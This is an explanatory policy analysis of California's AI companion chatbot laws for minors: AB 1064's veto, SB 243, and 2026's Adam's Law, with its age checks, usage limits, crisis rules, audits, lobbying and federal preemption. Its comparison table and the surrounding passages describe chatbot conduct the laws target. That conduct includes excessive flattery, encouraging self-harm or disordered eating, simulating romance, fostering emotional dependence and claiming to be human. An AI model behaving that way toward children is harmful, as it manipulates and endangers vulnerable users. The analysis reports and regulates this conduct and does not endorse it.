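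This defense is weaker for the final bill. Most of the listed conduct depends on what the chatbot says, so a court could easily have found the restrictions content-based and applied strict scrutiny. *Ginsberg* would have supported the restrictions on sexual material but not those on flattery or dieting. Supporters could have argued that a chatbot encouraging one child to hurt himself is very different from a violent game on a store shelf, and I think a court might well have agreed about self-harm. The validation clause would have been the hardest to defend. Because the bill made its provisions severable, a court could have struck down that clause and kept the rest.

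### 13 October 2025

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after announcing, on a Monday, that he had signed SB 243 and other laws on children and technology. "Our children's safety is not for sale," he said in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The other laws included two bills by Bauer-Kahan, on warning labels for social media and on deepfake pornography, and the age-signal law AB 1043.

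In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that its restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban". A few sentences later he dropped the "may", writing that California could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by preventing them from using these tools "altogether". He cited SB 243 as evidence that he had already acted, but overstated the law by saying it would prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. He promised to work with the legislature the next year on a bill that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely. He didn't mention the First Amendment or the cost to the state.

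Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). TechNet thanked the governor and said the bill had threatened students' access to AI learning tools. OpenAI praised SB 243, which James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called "basically a Nothing Burger". Steyer blamed the veto on "tremendous pressure" from the industry and promised to try again in 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2025, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*).

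### Did Newsom give in to the industry?

Newsom's reasoning closely matched the arguments TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had made in their letters and ads. He had also vetoed California's most sweeping AI safety bill the year before, after technology companies opposed it. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the September amendments to SB 243 that won over CCIA. Padilla confirmed that he had worked closely with the governor's office.

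Newsom signed SB 243 even though TechNet still opposed it and the American Innovators Network had asked him to veto both bills. He also didn't repeat the industry's weaker claims, such as CCIA's warning that California could lose up to $40 billion a year in tax revenue, a worst case that assumed the state would miss out on most of AI's economic benefits. The industry objection he did adopt was partly correct, since very few companies could have met the "foreseeably capable" test.

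Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, if only by repeatedly putting the "total ban" argument in front of Newsom, but the spending figures can't show that it changed his mind. A better reason to doubt his explanation is that the problem looked fixable. Legislators could have replaced "not foreseeably capable" with a duty to take reasonable measures and narrowed the validation clause, and his office was already helping to rewrite SB 243 that month. Yet after the veto, Weiss told Axios that Common Sense Media still needed "a better understanding of what the governor's concerns are", which suggests that nobody in the administration had offered the bill's sponsor a specific fix.

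## After the veto: ballot measures, Adam's Law and federal action

After the veto, Common Sense Media first tried to bypass the legislature by proposing a ballot initiative on children and AI. In California, anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative, and on 9 January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals. The joint measure covered age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

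The merger spared both organizations a campaign against each other, but a company facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death was now helping to write the rules. In March, a coalition of child safety and technology policy groups published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law".

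Critics also objected that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to amend the measure. That is more flexible than California's default, which requires voters to approve any legislative change to a law they passed, and AB 1064 had cleared the two-thirds threshold in both houses. But a simple majority can amend an ordinary law, whereas just over a third of either house could have blocked a fix to the measure.

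Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the ballot initiative. Supporters and opponents of the bills that followed seemed to agree that the legislature was a better place to settle the matter. The bills still borrowed the initiative's framework.

### Two bills become one

On 17 February 2026 Padilla introduced SB 1119, and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan introduced a twin bill, AB 2023. Padilla's office announced that the three legislators had amended the bills together. Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on such a bill.

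The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39–0 on 19 May, and the Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66–8 a week later. Only one needed to reach the governor, and on 30 August Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). The Assembly had amended SB 1119 twice that month, most recently on 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill 64–4 on 31 August, and the Senate concurred 39–0 the same day. Newsom signed it on 10 September, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. One of those puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, CalMatters reported.

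Common Sense Media backed both bills in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at the University of San Diego, opposed SB 1119 in April, according to a Senate committee's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if it borrowed from S 9051, a 2026 bill that built on AB 1064's language and had recently passed New York's legislature. California's Assembly privacy committee also suggested following S 9051 to prohibit simulated intimacy, affection or friendship more clearly.

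### OpenAI's change of position

In 2025 OpenAI's trade group TechNet fought AB 1064, and OpenAI argued against state AI laws in general. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president of global policy, wrote favorably about a federal moratorium on them. A year later his colleague Ann O'Leary negotiated SB 1119 with its three authors and said OpenAI was "happy to support this bill", according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Sources described some of the talks as tense but didn't say what the hardest points were.

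The bill had also changed. AB 1064 would probably have kept minors off the usual version of ChatGPT, whereas SB 1119 lets them use it with restrictions. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, including memory settings and alerts to parents, so it had a head start on several of the new duties. O'Leary expected the law to "set the standard for AI youth safety", which gave OpenAI a reason to help write it.

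But OpenAI had not abandoned the idea of a national rule. Lehane calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", and the company's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Brockman's donations are personal, but they make it hard to read OpenAI's support for one California bill as a sign that it now favors state regulation in general.

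Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. That slightly overstates the exemption, since the enacted text still requires an operator that excludes minors to meet the age assurance rules and publish a description of how it does so.

### What industry still opposed

In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended to remove "overly prescriptive" requirements. TechNet objected that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would cost startups too much.

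The August amendments addressed many of these complaints. Legislators repealed SB 243's separate duties for known minors, which removed most of the overlap. They cut audits from once a year to once every two years and exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. They dropped punitive damages and a plan to give researchers access to audit data. The June version would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm, but the final duty is much narrower.

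But not all of the August changes favored industry. The June version would have turned off push notifications only during certain hours, but the final law turns them off entirely by default. Legislators also added rules against simulated romance and emotional reliance, which gave children's advocates part of what they had asked for.

### Who counts as a child

Adam's Law uses SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so it can cover general-purpose products like ChatGPT. The main difference is that operators can no longer avoid the protections for minors by not knowing a user's age. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

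To determine age, an operator starts with the signal that devices and app stores must send under AB 1043. If the signal doesn't establish the user's age, the operator must "reasonably" determine that the user is not a minor, the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong expect this standard to matter most for people who use chatbots in a web browser. The attorney general's draft rules for the social media law permit facial age estimation and government identification but reject a user's own statement of age. Browser users may therefore face stricter checks than app users, since the device signal can rely on an age that someone typed in.

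An operator that doesn't want to check ages can treat every user as a child. Adults would then face children's time limits, which the operator could lift for a user only if it had actual knowledge that the user was an adult. Few general-purpose services are likely to choose this option.

### Default limits and the crisis rule

For users under 18, Adam's Law requires default settings that only a parent can change. These settings stop a continuous session after one hour, though the law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session begins. They also limit total use of an operator's companion chatbots to two hours a day. SB 243 required only that a 15-year-old be reminded to take a break, but under Adam's Law he would lose access for the rest of the day once he reached the two-hour limit. He could still move to another company's chatbot.

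The limits apply to homework as well as personal conversations if the chatbot meets the definition. A parent can extend them, but a teenager with no linked parent account cannot change the defaults. This will be a nuisance for some 17-year-olds, and it gives teenagers a reason to lie about their age.

The defaults also turn off memory between conversations, with exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. These users can save and continue old chats, as long as the operator doesn't use the chats to build a lasting profile. An operator may also give them full memory by default if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening. Adam Raine was 16, so how much the memory rule would protect someone his age depends on how good those controls are.

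The crisis rule is also weaker than some descriptions suggest. If an operator determines a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm exists, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. CalMatters reported that operators would have to alert parents, and *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, likewise describes "provisions requiring notice to a parent". But an operator can meet the requirement by connecting the child to a crisis line, without telling a parent. One reason to allow this is that some children are in danger from their parents, and the law forbids the alert where it would risk serious harm to the child.

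Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in circumstances tied to the chatbot conversations, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and, if practicable, notify a parent. Read literally, the duty to keep records begins only after the operator has sent a crisis notice to a parent or learned of actual harm. An operator that offers only the crisis line may have no duty under this section to preserve a conversation about an imminent threat. That seems like an oversight, since those records could later show whether the safeguards worked.

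### From "foreseeably capable" to "reasonable measures"

Adam's Law replaces AB 1064's "foreseeably capable" test with a requirement to take "reasonable measures to prevent" a longer list of conduct. The table compares the two lists.

| Conduct | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, drugs and eating | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating | Nearly the same, with disordered eating defined by clinical standards |
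| Violence and crime | Encouraging violence, harm to others or illegal activity | Encouraging physical or severe emotional harm to others; no general rule on illegal activity |
| Therapy | Offering mental health therapy without direct supervision by a licensed or credentialed professional | Trying to diagnose or treat any health problem, unless the chatbot is designed for this and federally regulated as a medical device |
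| Seeking help | Discouraging the child from seeking help | Discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with a professional or suitable adult |
| Sex and romance | Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Obscene or sexual abuse material, including deepfakes; expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child |
| Sycophancy | Putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Praise or flattery that is excessive for the context |
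| Engagement | Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards | Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often |
| Claims about the chatbot | No rule | Claiming to be human, conscious, sentient or capable of emotion, or to understand the child through a special relationship |
| Emotional reliance | No rule | Encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
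| Money | No rule | Asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; showing ads that break the law's advertising rules |
| Secrecy | No rule | Encouraging the child to evade parental controls or hide use |

The change in standard matters more than any single item. If a chatbot praises a girl for not eating, its operator can now argue that it tested the model, trained it to recognize eating disorders and fixed problems as they appeared. One bad answer would not prove a violation. Operators can comply with this law, which was arguably not true of AB 1064, but a family that sues will have to show what reasonable safeguards would have looked like.

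The new sycophancy rule is also narrower than AB 1064's. Telling a child that Santa Claus is real isn't flattery, so that objection to AB 1064 no longer applies. AB 1064 would have covered a chatbot that agrees with a paranoid teenager without flattering them, but the new rule probably doesn't unless the agreement breaks another rule on the list.

The sexual content rule may have a similar gap, because "obscene" is a legal term that doesn't cover everything sexually explicit. The ban on simulated romance should fill much of that gap and, unlike SB 243's rule on explicit images, it applies to text.

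Under the additions, a companion app's characters could still be friendly to minors and talk about their day, but the operator would have to try to stop the characters from acting as if they are in love, claiming feelings or encouraging emotional dependence. This would remove much of what companion apps sell but still allow homework help.

The new list still raises the First Amendment dispute. In July the Assembly privacy committee argued that AI output may get less protection than human speech because no person chooses the words. It noted that the judge in the Setzer case had rejected Character.AI's free speech defense and let the case proceed. The case has since settled, so it won't produce an appeals court ruling on the question. The committee also described the bill's targets as "abhorrent content" that would probably create liability if a human adult said it to a child, which is a good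 argument for restricting encouragement of suicide but a weak one for restricting excessive praise.

### Assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. Operators that admit minors must also publish a child safety policy. They may not sell children's personal information or use what a child says in chat to build an advertising profile, though they can show ads related to an interest the child mentions in the current session.

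Legislators wrote two versions of the audit rules. The second should apply, because it depended on a separate bill on AI auditors that became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Existing chatbots need a first audit by 1 January 2029. The operator must publish a summary and send a fuller one to the attorney general, who can demand the confidential report "for cause". The revenue exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, so until 2032 the audits will mainly apply to large companies with general-purpose products.

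Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike AB 1064, the law makes clear that penalties apply per child, so a negligent violation affecting a million children could cost up to $5 billion.

Children who suffer actual harm, or parents on their behalf, can sue for actual damages and a court order. Claims for emotional harm require serious distress, and claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings and listed conduct, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. The law leaves other legal claims intact, so families can still bring wrongful death suits like the Raines'.

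The starting dates are also a problem. The age rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the other protections start on 1 July. SB 1119 does not delay its repeal of SB 243's duties for known minors until July. Unless another law fills the gap, neither law will require operators to give minors break reminders or limit sexual content for those six months. SB 243's crisis protocol will still apply to everyone.

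### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven technology companies on the day SB 243 passed, according to *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The agency ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. Such an inquiry can inform later enforcement but doesn't create new rules for chatbots.

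In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The ban would go further than Adam's Law, which lets minors use companion chatbots with restrictions.

President Trump, by contrast, has tried to limit state AI laws generally. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws that conflict with a national framework, but said this proposal should not preempt otherwise lawful child safety laws. That exception limits what the administration recommends to Congress, but it doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law by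 itself.

By June 2026 the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to limit some state AI laws in return for support for child online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). They had no agreement or bill text yet. Such a deal could help children in states with weak rules, but it could hurt those in California if Congress adopted a weaker standard and barred states from going further. The super PAC that Brockman helps fund was still seeking preemption in September, after OpenAI had endorsed Adam's Law.

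Adam's Law doesn't require operators to do anything that would violate federal law. This avoids some direct conflicts, but Congress could still override the law by expressly preempting state rules on companion chatbots.
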